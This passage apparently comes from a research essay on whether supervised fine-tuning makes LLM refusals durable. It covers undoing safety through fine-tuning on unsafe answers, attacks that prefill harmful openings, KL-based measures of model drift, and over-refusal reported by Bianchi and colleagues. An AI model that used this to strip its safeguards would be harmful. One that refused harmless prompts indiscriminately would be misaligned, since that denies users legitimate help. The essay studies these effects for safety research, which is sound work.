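Huang and colleagues come closer to varying only the length of training. They taught the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B to follow instructions using Alpaca, then trained them for different numbers of steps on safe answers written by Qwen3-8B, and finally on unsafe answers from BeaverTails. The share of safe replies returned rapidly to its starting level, however long the safety training had lasted.

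This is good evidence that longer SFT does not by itself make refusals durable. Because the starting models had no RLHF, it also partly fills the gap in evidence about how durable refusals from SFT alone are. However, Qwen3-8B, a finished chat model, wrote the safe answers, so the experiment does not completely isolate SFT. It also did not supply harmful openings, so it does not show whether the longer runs had made safety deeper before the unsafe training began.

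The longer runs still left a lasting change. Huang and colleagues took models whose safety had fallen back to about the original level and trained them on the safe answers again. The models that had received more safety training in the first stage relearned faster. Two models can therefore behave alike on harmful requests but have weights that differ because of their earlier training, and a defender who measures closeness by behaviour alone would miss that difference.

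### How far SFT moves a model

The reply also depends on the claim that SFT without a penalty stays near its starting model. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared SFT with reinforcement learning and found that SFT moved further from the starting model for the same performance on a new task.

In their language experiments, the researchers trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use. They used the same prompts for both methods. The reinforcement learning was GRPO with a reward for correct answers and no KL penalty. Because results depend on settings such as the learning rate, they trained dozens of models with each method and compared the best trade-offs between learning new abilities and keeping old ones.

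SFT lost more of the model's earlier abilities at equal accuracy on the new task. The loss followed the KL divergence between the starting model $\pi_0$ and the trained model $\pi$, measured on prompts from the new task:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[D_{\text{KL}}\!\left(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x)\right)\right]$$

This KL divergence takes the two distributions in the opposite order from the RLHF penalty. A quadratic function of it explained 96% of the variation in forgetting ($R^2 = 0.96$) in a small image-classification experiment and 71% in the language experiments.

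Shenfeld and colleagues compared four objectives on the chemistry task to find out why SFT moved further. GRPO and a simpler method that trains only on the model's own correct answers stayed closer. SFT and SimPO, which train on answers written elsewhere, moved further. The simpler method amounts to SFT on self-written answers, so the SFT loss alone does not make a model move far. The source of the answers matters more. Base models trained on refusals by human annotators or GPT-3.5-turbo also learn from answers written elsewhere, so they belong with the group that moved further.

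These experiments did not use refusal tasks, and the starting model was already a chat model, so we can't use them to determine how far any refusal-trained model has moved. But they show that we can't assume SFT keeps a model close to its starting point just because it is fine-tuning, and that reinforcement learning without the KL penalty doesn't necessarily move a model far.

The greater distance also need not mean greater depth. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that the closest distribution in which every answer earns the reward is the starting distribution with the unrewarded answers removed. Suppose the reward depends only on whether an answer opens with a refusal, which the base model's answers do 1% of the time. The closest solution then has a KL divergence from the base model of $-\ln 0.01 \approx 4.6$ nats, all of it in the choice of opening.

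Now suppose that SFT teaches one wording, which the base model uses in 5% of its refusals. The divergence rises to $-\ln(0.01 \times 0.05) \approx 7.6$ nats. The additional 3 nats come from making the refusals more uniform, which teaches the model nothing about what to do after a harmful opening.

In the image experiment, measures of how far the weights had moved explained only 34% to 58% of the variation in forgetting. Some large moves caused no forgetting, and some small ones caused a good deal. A sweep over the amount of training could therefore support implicit closeness if distance is measured in the weights but contradict it if distance is measured in the outputs, or the reverse.

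### Over-refusal and lost ability

Heavier training can also improve safety test scores for reasons unrelated to depth. One such reason is over-refusal, which Bianchi and colleagues saw with 2,000 safety examples. They suspect that the training data contained too few harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. A model that refuses this readily might also break off more prefilled answers, harmful or not.

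Experimenters can check for this by prefilling harmless answers too. If heavier training makes the model abandon a half-written recipe as often as a half-written guide to burglary, the model has learned to refuse indiscriminately, but if it abandons only the guide, it has learned to recognise harm in the text so far.

Loss of ability can lower the ASR as well, because a damaged model may continue a harmful opening with useless text that a judge scores as harmless. According to *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026), this damage can arise because the gradient of the safety loss may have components along directions in weight space that support abilities from pretraining, so an update that improves safety can also weaken those abilities.

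Bianchi and colleagues saw little sign of such damage at their training strength. When the number of safety examples rose from zero to 2,000, LLaMA-7B's accuracy went from 77.2% to 77.1% on BoolQ, a reading test with yes-or-no questions, and from 79.7% to 79.3% on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. But a test of implicit closeness needs much heavier training, and these results are only weak evidence that heavier training would do no damage.

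A damaged model would also diverge from its base on ordinary text, so that divergence cannot be used to measure how deep the safety is. In the profiles by Sun and colleagues, the KL was high on safety data and low on general data, but heavy SFT on a mixture of refusals and general instructions could produce the reverse.
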